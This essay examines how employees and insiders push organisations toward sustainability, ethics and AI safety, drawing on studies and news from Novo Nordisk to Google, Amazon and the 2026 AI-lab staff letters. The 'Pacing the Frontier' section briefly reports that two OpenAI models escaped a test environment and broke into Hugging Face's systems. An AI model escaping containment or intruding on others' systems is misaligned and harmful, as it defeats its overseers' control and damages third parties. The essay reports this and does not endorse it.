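Kellogg Insight's *Sustainability Is a Team Effort* describes one effort that succeeded and one that failed. In the first, consumers had never asked the company to clean up its supply chain, and some suppliers resisted outright. But a series of good meetings led the company to launch an environmental purchasing policy and create a post to guide suppliers. The second, an effort to design greener products, made no progress even though new regulations were on the way, because the people discussing it never settled on a common focus.

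Soderstrom and Weber found that the energy often came from people who began to care about sustainability because they enjoyed working on the problem. They had expected it to come from employees who already cared. In their model, each encounter can change what people want, whom they feel committed to, and how much political influence they have the next time. The formal structure comes at the end of this process, so a movement that asks a company for a sustainability officer may get one who has nobody to work with if those encounters never took place.

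It is hard to judge from one company how far this goes. Meetings are probably more pleasant when a project is succeeding than when it is stuck, so the good interactions may partly result from success. Redesigning medical products is presumably also harder than rewriting purchasing terms.

Allies can also cause problems. When Novo Nordisk's team prepared its report on Russia, the subsidiary wanted to include a photograph of its general manager with a key political figure. The team fought this, fearing that people would associate the company with homophobia. It concluded that local managers were using the reports for their own business ends, and began to train them and involve them in the writing. In Japan the writing took a year, and the team then trained all the middle managers and sent material to more than 3,000 employees.

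### From a favour to a procedure

Sustainability staff try to turn a concession into a procedure with an owner and a budget, so that it continues after the manager who granted it moves on. Augustine reports that students at one Ivy League university persuaded the administration to commit to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and that this commitment led to the university's first professional sustainability post. Similarly, after Novo Nordisk launched its Blueprints in Indonesia, a vice-president called the process a best practice and said her team would see how to "package" it for other subsidiaries.

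The largest body of evidence on this step comes from people who are only partly insiders. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group that works with companies, places graduate students in organisations for ten weeks through its Climate Corps to work on energy projects. The programme ran more than 760 projects at nearly 400 organisations between 2008 and 2016. Schifeling and Soderstrom (2022), in *Advancing Reform*, call the students "embedded activists" because they work inside the host organisation while drawing on EDF's experts, examples and encouragement.

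One fellow went to a company to look for savings in lighting and cooling. He found some, but he also noticed that nobody there managed energy systematically, and he recommended that the company set up a way to do so. Later fellows took up his recommendation and were soon looking at the company's energy investments as a whole.

Schifeling and Soderstrom studied the 2016 cohort of 126 fellows at 99 hosts, about two-thirds of which were companies. They surveyed the fellows three times during the placement, interviewed 55 people connected with the programme, and compared each project's original plan with its final public summary. They counted any reform that appeared only in the summary as a new solution. The average fellow added 2.6 of these, and only 8 percent added none.

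They then analysed 80 projects with fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome, where a regression would usually estimate the effect of each condition separately. The method suited their argument that a host's support and its uncertainty pull in opposite directions. Temple University's *Aligning Activist and Corporate Incentives* (2022) explains that hosts which strongly supported climate work gave the fellows resources but had fixed opinions about what to do. Hosts with vaguer ideas gave them more freedom but could offer little help.

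Fellows needed EDF's outside resources most at hosts that had done either very little about climate change or a great deal. The resources presumably supplied knowledge that nobody had at the least experienced hosts, and at the most experienced ones they helped fellows suggest ideas the sustainability department had not already thought of. An experienced office can apparently hinder new ideas on its own subject.

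EDF surveyed the hosts 15 months after the fellowships; 68 answered and 31 did not. Of those that answered, 93 percent said they had used some or all of the recommendations, but a host could truthfully say that after changing a few light bulbs. EDF helped fund the research, and every host had asked for a fellow, so the study is weak evidence about companies that don't want outside help. Where hosts didn't act, the usual reasons were a lack of capital, internal disagreement, or the departure of the project's champion. A procedure with a budget and an owner would help with the lack of capital and the champion's departure.

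### What a demand loses on the way

A demand changes as all these people work on it. In its report on Indonesia, the Blueprint team chose the problems "most acutely in need of attention", but in later reports it chose those where the company could have the biggest impact. In Turkey that meant setting aside awareness and affordability, partly because the country had universal health care. The team also narrowed the company's responsibility to what the company was already good at, which made the idea easier for managers to accept and relieved the company of some expectations. Girschik warns that this can dilute activists' purposes, citing research on how companies turn climate demands into business as usual.

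Augustine measured the loss. From 2006 the new campus sustainability managers wrote a common rating tool, known as STARS, which set out what their job covered. The movement that had campaigned for their posts gave social justice the same weight as the environment, and so did the first draft. Hundreds of managers then commented anonymously on successive drafts. Augustine coded all 1,347 comments, traced what happened to each of the 122 proposed indicators, interviewed 29 managers and spent 50 hours observing one at work.

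| Category in the first draft | Indicators proposed | Indicators cut |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility and community engagement | 32 | 20 (63%) |
| Operations | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Governance and finance | 23 | 4 (17%) |
| Education and research | 31 | 8 (26%) |

The indicators that managers cut included a living wage for contractors and benefits for domestic partners. One commenter asked whether partner benefits were really a sustainability issue or merely "opportunistic". Others worried that trustees would see an agenda, or that diversity was too hard to measure. Augustine found hardly any sign that trustees had objected. The managers cut the indicators because they expected trouble, which she calls self-censoring.

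Some of the cuts are easy to defend. A 104-page organising guide from the movement covered animal rights, unionisation, Indigenous rights and wilderness protection, and an office that took on all of these would probably have handled most of them badly. The narrower tool did well on its own terms, with more than 400 colleges and universities using it by 2016. But Augustine thinks the drift may be worse elsewhere. Universities need students' fees, which gave these student campaigners more leverage than most movements have over the organisations they want to change.

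The managers said they belonged to the movement, and several described financial or personal sacrifices they had made for the work. But they didn't want to be taken for activists, and the title of Augustine's paper adapts one manager's remark. Another saw an activist as someone who works hard and rarely gets anywhere. She wanted to be "like water on a rock", dripping unseen until the rock breaks.

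The usual reply to the charge that translation spoils the demand is that small wins accumulate and a noisy insider soon has no influence left. This is reasonable as an argument about timing, and the managers who made it had seen students come and go. But it doesn't cover the demands they had dropped. They could accumulate small wins on energy and buildings, where they had tasks, but they were no longer trying to win anything on contractors' pay or partner benefits.

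### Working for divestment in secret

A few years after the managers settled on their tool, students began a new campaign to make universities sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The managers had cut or weakened most of the indicators on investment, so divestment was officially outside their responsibilities. One manager had put divestment into his university's sustainability plan, but his supervisor had it removed.

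Amazon's climate employees put their demands to the company in public, but many of the campus managers chose to help in secret. The manager Augustine observed told her flatly that he wouldn't take a stance. But over the following months he arranged the money and student support to bring the campaign's most prominent figure to speak, then sat in the back row while students in orange shirts introduced the speaker. Another manager closed his office door before telling her how he had shaped the debate. A third urged students to use their collective power but asked them not to tell anyone she had said so.

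These managers acted as brokers who knew the administration and gave the students money and advice. What this achieved is hard to say, since Augustine doesn't try to show that universities with such managers were more likely to divest. The arrangement also depended on students who were already campaigning. No new movement took up the other issues the managers had cut, such as college affordability, and the managers didn't return to them, even in secret.

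*From Movements to Managers* (Augustine and King, 2024) uses the careers of 800 people in campus sustainability to study who gets these jobs. People with more experience in the environmental movement were more likely to become sustainability managers, but their advantage shrank as the posts became a formal part of the organisation. An established office may therefore contain fewer people with friends in the movement than a new one. It can still be useful to campaigners. None of the managers Augustine interviewed described deep involvement in the campus movement before taking the job, but many worked for divestment behind the scenes.

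## The case that formal structures weaken insiders

The campus sustainability managers cut partner benefits from their rating tool because they expected trouble, although no trustee had ordered them to. Critics of formal structures think such posts lead most of the people who hold them to censor themselves, and that a movement can lose more than it gains when a company gives its sympathisers formal roles.

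Critics of these structures start with hiring. Suppose campaigners object that a company's facial recognition software misidentifies Black people, and the company sets up an ethics team. It will probably hire someone who thinks better data would fix the software and who gets on with engineers, rather than a campaigner who wants a ban. The company then pays her salary and controls her access to the product she is supposed to criticise. She notices that managers listen when she talks about error rates and lose interest when she asks whether the police should have the software at all, so she talks about error rates. When the campaigners come back, the press office tells reporters that a team is working on the problem.

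Sociologists have called this co-optation since Philip Selznick's 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government agency that built dams and promoted farming in the South. In Selznick's account, when the agency brought outsiders in, powerful farming interests gained real influence and shifted its policy towards their own, while ordinary farmers got seats on local committees and a share of the administrative work but little power. Critics charge that ethics teams and diversity councils treat insiders like those ordinary farmers, giving them responsibility for decisions that other people make.

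A related criticism is that formal structures can be decoupled from practice or from results. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from earlier organisational theory. In the first form, a company publishes a fairness policy that nobody applies. In the second, every team completes the fairness checklist but the products stay as unfair as before. Insiders can expose an ignored policy fairly easily, but a checklist that everyone completes is harder to challenge because their colleagues are doing exactly what the policy requires. Theorists expect the second form where outcomes are hard to measure, which is true of most of what ethics staff work on.

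### Climate commitments at five Australian companies

The best-known evidence for the critics is Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg's 2017 study *An Inconvenient Truth*, which followed five large Australian companies in banking, insurance, energy, manufacturing and media from 2005 to 2015. All five began with serious-sounding promises on climate change, and the study describes how those promises weakened in three stages.

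In the first stage, framing, senior executives presented climate change as a matter of business strategy, with risks to manage and markets to win. In the second, localising, managers turned this into practical programmes, such as saving energy, selling greener products and getting staff involved. In the last, normalising, executives cut the programmes back or folded them into vaguer ones under headings like "sustainability" and "resilience". They did this when new chief executives wanted to return to basics, profits fell, or a new opportunity in fossil fuels came up.

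Translating insiders' goals into business terms, which Girschik compared to a Trojan horse at Novo Nordisk, looks much riskier on this view. A sustainability manager who wins approval for an energy-saving programme because it pays for itself has accepted that programmes should pay for themselves. That leaves her with little argument against a more profitable contract with a coal mine.

Wright and Nyberg also found that criticism drove the process. Complaints kept exposing the tension between dealing with climate change and making money, and managers relieved it by moving the programme closer to what the company already did. This conflicts with campaigners' expectation that criticism keeps a company honest. The French LGBT activists who denounced their employers' empty commitments got better programmes, perhaps because a training course costs little and threatens no product, whereas serious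 climate policy threatens an energy company's main product.

*Challenging the saga of corporate climate champions*, a review of Wright and Nyberg's earlier book on the subject, extends the point to people. It treats the campaign group representatives who work inside fossil-fuel companies as evidence that those companies absorb their adversaries.

The study covers only five companies, and Australian politics may explain some of the pattern. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014, so every company in the study lost a reason to cut emissions just before the research ended. The study also doesn't compare these companies with any that never had a sustainability office. It shows that the offices failed to protect the commitments, but not that insiders would have done better without them. Wright and Nyberg's conclusions are mostly about policy. In *We can’t rely on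 corporations to save us from climate change* (LSE Business Review, 2018), they call for mandatory regulation of fossil fuel extraction and use.

### Ethics staff at technology companies

Technology companies began hiring people to work on ethics in the late 2010s, and researchers soon began interviewing them. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers called these people "ethics owners", because "owning" a project in corporate jargon means answering for it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on ethics or had done so, and spent about 40 hours at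 industry events in 2022.

Nearly all the ethics owners named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. One of them, at a company that sells software to other businesses, said she translated outside demands into things her colleagues could act on. For example, she turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening customers. She also spent a fair amount of her paid time criticising her own industry. She fits the sense of "broker" used here almost exactly, and her example is evidence against the crudest version of the critics' case, that companies hire only people who will keep quiet.

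Outside pressure stayed important after the hiring. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations most commonly acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some interviewees used this in meetings, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found out about a problem. An insider who argues this way loses her best argument if campaigners and reporters relax because the company now has an ethics team.

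#### What staff could say

Metcalf and colleagues think three of the industry's own beliefs limited what ethics owners could propose. Meritocracy is the belief that people with technical talent are the right people to judge any problem, including whether a harm is realistic. Technological solutionism is the belief that every problem has a technical fix, which is why companies liked checklists and software that measures bias. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market rewards good solutions, so ethics must not cost much. None of these beliefs leaves room for an objection to a whole line of business.

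Ethics staff adapted how they presented their work. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call Kate had worked on AI ethics at several companies and very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, because she thought they were loaded. Instead, she told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." She was restating a demand, as happens at the second step of the route, and it often worked, since everyone wants a better product. But several interviewees mentioned cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, and an offer to improve the product is poorly suited to raising that.

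An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention ran into the same limit. His job was to find out whether slowing the platform down would make it more responsible. To persuade managers, he had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

#### Who decided, and who took the risk

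Most product teams were friendly, but ethics staff lacked authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Ethics staff often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model, when changing it would delay the launch. Companies also reorganised constantly, which broke up the relationships that staff relied on in place of authority. The intern had three bosses in three months. When Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers at big technology companies whether their company had a team for responsible AI, one of the six who answered had heard of such a team.

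The study's most important finding is that, because no procedure required anyone to consider harms, a harm came up only if an individual employee raised it, and she bore the consequences. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he could see himself spotting a problem around a launch and having to blow the whistle without any protection. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said that the people who treated the work as a vocation tended to come from marginalised groups. So the people who felt most obliged to speak often had the least protection when they did.

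Rakova and colleagues had found much the same thing three years earlier. Eleven of their 26 interviewees did the work on their own time, and some had trouble explaining it in their performance reviews. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers, some of whom put their careers at risk, had found possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Insiders had acted before the structure existed, as they did in the employee networks that won partner benefits. But the employees who took the risk didn't necessarily get the new jobs, and 8 of the 15 interviewees with official roles had come from outside the organisation.

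These findings rest on what ethics staff said about their own jobs. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who refused may have had worse experiences than those who took part, or they may have been content. Andrew Smart, a co-author, worked at Google Research, which probably helped the team understand what it heard. None of the three studies measured whether products got better or worse.

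By contrast, a few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval for any product the assessment marked as sensitive. Most of them liked this process. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran on their early results, several groups went further and asked that people at different levels, from individual employees to the board, be able to veto an AI system without managers overruling them. So even people frustrated with weak structures mostly wanted to strengthen them rather than abolish them.

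#### After 2022

The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a race to release AI products, and several companies have since cut their ethics teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team that month, including its head, Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the study with Rakova. Microsoft closed one of its ethics teams in March 2023, though it kept its central Office of Responsible AI, and Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023.

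In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), technology journalist Casey Newton describes a cycle he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a while. Then executives lose interest and cut the team's resources, and some of its members speak out. The company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Newton is generalising from a few well-known cases, and he would have been less likely to hear about teams that quietly carried on.

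Later research found that ethics staff had gained more procedures but not much more power. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), by Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer, draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in industry. These staff had become good at building reusable tools and processes, but they still had little authority over products. They got furthest when they presented ethics as quality control or as preparation for coming regulation. This was Kate's method, and it had apparently become standard. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer worry that it leaves a narrow kind of ethics, with no room for objections unrelated to quality or compliance.

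### Google's external ethics council

In June 2018 Google published AI principles after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on them. The eight members included academics in privacy, philosophy and computing, a former US diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a report.

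The council never met. Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher, announced within days that he would not take part. On 1 April a group of employees published a petition asking Google to remove James, citing her opposition to legal protection for transgender people and her views on immigration. They argued that someone with those views should not advise on technology that already worked badly for transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 employees signed. James later wrote that she had wanted to help and had faced hostility. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

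The case concerns the third step of the route, where a demand reaches a body entitled to consider it. The council would formally have been a new place to take demands, but Google had chosen its members, its subjects and the number of its meetings, and the council could only advise. Many employees evidently concluded that giving James a seat would help Google with conservative politicians more than the council would help anyone harmed by Google's products. This is the critics' point about selection, except that Google had picked someone agreeable to a different audience.

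The petition also shows how much easier it is for employees to stop a body than to get a better one. They had asked Google to remove one member, but Google got rid of all eight and did not set up another council of the same kind. Internal committees kept reviewing projects against the principles, out of public view. A defender of formal structures could fairly say that a flawed council with a published report would have given outsiders more to work with than those internal reviews did. The signatories would probably answer that the report would mainly have helped Google.

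### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team was a more substantial structure. Margaret Mitchell founded it, and Timnit Gebru joined in 2018 and led it with her. Gebru was already well known for *Gender Shades*, an audit with Joy Buolamwini that showed commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Google let the team publish research that was often critical of the industry.

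In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper on the risks of very large language models, the kind of system that now runs chatbots. They discussed the energy used to train the models, the prejudices in their training text, and the danger that readers mistake fluent output for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine. Gebru's manager approved the paper for submission to a conference, but in November a vice-president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees.

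Gebru asked who had objected and why. She said if Google would not meet certain conditions, including an explanation of the review, she would agree on a leaving date with her managers. She also wrote to an internal list for women and their allies, criticising the company's diversity work and telling colleagues that writing documents about it changed nothing. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

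Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had gone to reviewers one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. Colleagues replied that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts Timnit Gebru's departure had raised among staff but did not say the decision was wrong.

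In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. On 19 February Google dismissed her, saying that she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data outside the company. The same day, Dean announced changes to how Google reviewed research papers and handled some employees' departures. Google had just put its responsible AI work under another executive, Marian Croak. It did not publish the findings of its investigation into Gebru's case. Gebru later founded her own research institute. The conference published the paper in March, with Mitchell's name given as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

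At the fourth step of the route, someone with authority decides. The team knew more about the subject than almost anyone at Google, had two respected leaders and had a good publication record, but it could not approve its own paper. Managers above it approved research, and they were also responsible for Google's progress with language models. The team could speak freely as long as those managers did not object. Google offered no appeal to anyone outside that line of management, so once Gebru had disagreed with the decision, she could accept it or threaten to leave.

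Some facts count against the critics, though. The team gave two researchers several years, a salary and an audience to develop their criticism, and far more people heard of the paper because of how Google had treated its authors. The people still inside lost more. Two years later, many of Ali's interviewees mentioned Gebru as proof of what people from marginalised backgrounds risk in this field. Employees need to see only a few cases like this before they start choosing safer topics, and no record would show the papers they decided not to write.

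### When a responsibility professional is an activist

Claims about co-optation depend on the insider having belonged to a movement in the first place. According to *Defining occupational activism in an era of corporate social responsibility*, the founding studies of insider activism appeared in the late 1990s, and the subject grew in the 2010s, when progressive movements revived and large companies made social responsibility a regular part of their organisation. Jobs that touched on social change therefore multiplied while researchers were looking for activists, which is a reason to check whether the insiders they studied belonged to a movement.

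An ethics owner whom a company pays to find risks is doing her job when she finds them. The 11 people in Rakova's study who volunteered their time are easier to call activists, since nobody had told them to do the work. Metcalf and colleagues' sample included both team leaders whose titles covered ethics and two outspoken employees with no supervisory duties, and they may not all have wanted the same thing.

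For paid staff, the distinction between issue sellers and activists is probably the most useful guide. An activist keeps going after a refusal, even when this hurts her at work. Gebru meets this standard. Kate is harder to place, because someone who hides her aims behind product quality looks much like someone who cares only about product quality. The campus managers who secretly helped the divestment campaign were activists on that issue but ordinary administrators on contractors' pay.

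Counting people as activists because of their job titles overstates both how many activists there are and how often companies co-opt them. If a company hires a compliance lawyer to run its ethics office and she runs it like a compliance lawyer, the company has not co-opted an activist. The movement may have been wrong to expect anything else from her. We could instead judge people by how they respond when managers refuse them, but that can't identify an activist whose managers have always agreed with her.

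### What a hollow commitment is still good for

Defenders of formal structures don't usually deny that companies create them for show. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that corporate talk about social responsibility can lead to improvement even when a company does less than it says, because announcing an ideal gives people grounds to demand that the company meet it.

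Google's treatment of Gebru supports this up to a point. The company had promoted its commitment to ethical AI for years, which gave the letters and headlines much of their force. A company with no ethics team could have dismissed a critical researcher with far less embarrassment. The embarrassment led Google to apologize and adopt new procedures, but neither researcher got her job back.

The reply works best when the promise is specific enough for an employee to show that the company has broken it. Partner benefits were specific enough, "inclusion" mostly isn't, and fairness in AI was somewhere in between. When one of Ali's interviewees recommended tools for measuring how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked him whether the target was 80 or 85 percent, and he often had no legal standard or agreed answer to give them.

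Someone also has to be able to point out the breach. The French activists who denounced empty commitments generally had ordinary jobs in their companies and ran the LGBT networks alongside them. A member of an ethics team who denounces her employer is attacking the department that pays her, often with evidence that her contract forbids her to disclose. An outside group or an employee in another department may therefore get more use out of a hollow commitment than the people whose job is to carry it out. But they still need someone to tell them what is going on, and that person takes the same risk.

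Finally, the company must still want the reputation that the promise brought it. Google's 2018 principles listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons. Staff could quote that list to their managers for more than six years, until Google removed it in February 2025 and they could no longer cite it as a current commitment. Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation, especially with financial penalties, would make executives take ethics work more seriously. But some feared rules that treated every company alike, such as a requirement that all platforms collect demographic information about their users.

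## The case that insiders' power comes from collective action and resignation

Google's 2018 list of things it would not do with AI came out of a staff revolt, and no ethics committee had proposed it. People who hold the third view of insider activism think a company usually gives way first, because it depends on skilled employees who are hard to replace and who may refuse the work or leave. A committee or a written policy then records what they have won. If that is right, an ethics team's formal authority matters less than the number of engineers who would stop work if managers ignored the team.

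In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who could easily leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's starting example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even as they lost customers to lorries, because the customers who would have complained most had left.

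### Google staff and Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its employees learned this only in early 2018. By April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The number of signatures later passed 4,000, or about one employee in twenty, and around a dozen resigned.

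Nine engineers went further than signing and refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that Google needed to win more sensitive government work. Managers postponed it. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai published the AI principles six days later. They ruled out weapons, though Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

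The written policy came last, as the third view predicts. The contract was also easier for Google to give up because it was small, reportedly worth about $9 million, and newspapers were covering the revolt closely. Other contractors continued working on Maven, so the revolt mainly changed who did the work.

When Google dropped the list in February 2025, no revolt of similar size followed. Google had laid off 12,000 people in early 2023 and dismissed about 50 in 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Employees who had watched this had less reason to think that Google couldn't do without them. The third view explains both the original promise and its revision, because on that view Google made the promise under staff pressure in 2018 and could easily withdraw it once staff had less power.

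### Amazon's climate employees

In late 2018 a group of Amazon employees who owned company shares filed a shareholder proposal asking for a plan on climate change. The following April they published an open letter to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, which more than 8,700 colleagues eventually signed. Shareholders rejected the proposal in May.

The group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, then called a walkout for 20 September 2019, the day of a worldwide climate strike. It wanted zero emissions by 2030, no custom cloud contracts for oil and gas companies, and an end to funding for politicians or lobbyists who denied climate change. More than 1,800 employees had said they would take part. On 19 September Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a commitment to reach net zero carbon by 2040.

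The walkout very likely influenced the date of Amazon's announcement. But the announcement included an order for 100,000 electric vans from Rivian, a manufacturer in which Amazon had invested that February, so part of the plan must have been under way before anyone called a walkout. The employees may have brought the pledge forward and made it more ambitious. They did not win the demand that would have lost Amazon customers, since Bezos said the company would keep serving oil and gas firms.

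In April 2020 Amazon dismissed two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa. They had been publicising a petition by warehouse workers who wanted better protection from Covid-19, and Amazon said they had broken internal policies. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, concluded a year later that the dismissals were illegal. Amazon settled in September 2021 and paid the two women their lost wages. The law gave them a remedy, but it took 17 months, and by then the group had lost two of its best-known organisers.

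### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that competition stopped any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world might need a way to buy time. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

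akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total passed 1,200 within a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatories with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer.

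| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough because they count sales staff and recruiters alongside researchers. Mowshowitz thinks a much larger proportion of the best-known names signed. He considers the letter a masterpiece of drafting. It asked only for preparation and avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", so people who disagreed about the size of the danger could sign it.

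The wording also made the letter a weak test of staff power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Signing a letter that your chief executive supports doesn't show that you would oppose him, as Google's staff did when they asked Pichai to give up the Maven contract he wanted to keep. Even so, 267 of the signatories on the first day's list were anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid strangers on the internet, but others perhaps thought that signing could still hurt them at work.

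No company had to do anything as a result. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. The usual defence of asking government is that a company that slowed down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful one. This is reasonable, but it reverses private politics, because employees and executives together asked government to act so that their companies could act.

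The letter may have mattered more for showing signatories who else was worried. By the end of October, at least five people on the July list had made much stronger statements under their own names: Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori of Google.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had worked for three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his bosses and considered a safety job there, but decided that even that "felt like being complicit in the race". On 8 September he resigned and explained why on X.

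Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces most of what the researcher wrote. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people admitted fears in private that they softened for the press. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but kept racing because it trusted nobody else to get there first. He hoped American labs would agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

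Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026), which describes him as a rank-and-file employee. Anthropic could presumably find another pre-training researcher, so scarcity explains little of his influence. He knew what his colleagues said to each other, and some of them confirmed his account. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Coxon's resignation also made it harder for sceptics to dismiss his warning as marketing, as they often do with such warnings.

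An Irish Times report, first published by The New York Times, describes the effect inside the companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." Staff at several labs met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development. That week Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published a long essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators.

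Politicians also reacted. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch" for AI. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, OpenAI's head of policy development answered "I don't know" when the council speaker pressed company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk.

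Coxon deserves only part of the credit for all this. Amodei had signed the July letter six weeks before the resignation, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, reports that both companies had already paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins. She also reports that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Altman's offer depended on other companies slowing down too. The break-ins had probably done most to frighten people, and Coxon's resignation gave them an occasion to say so in public.

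He also had to leave to become a broker. He can tell lawmakers what Anthropic's researchers thought in September 2026, but his knowledge will go out of date, and he no longer attends meetings where he could pass on what the lawmakers said.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and the DeepMind union

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, who had worked at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help employees act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that people considering leaving should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The Coalition supports employees who want to organise and is looking into which forms of organisation would suit them, but it has no public record yet of changing a company's decision.

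Employees at Google DeepMind's London office have gone much further, mainly over military work. In April 2026 Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. On 5 May staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, for about 1,000 employees. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists three demands: that Google restore its ban on AI weapons and mass surveillance tools, set up independent ethics oversight, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds. The first demand would bring back a promise that employees won through the Maven revolt and Google later withdrew.

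Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* reports that 98 percent of DeepMind staff who had already joined the CWU voted in support of the union drive. Headlines at the time claimed that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that no such vote had taken place.

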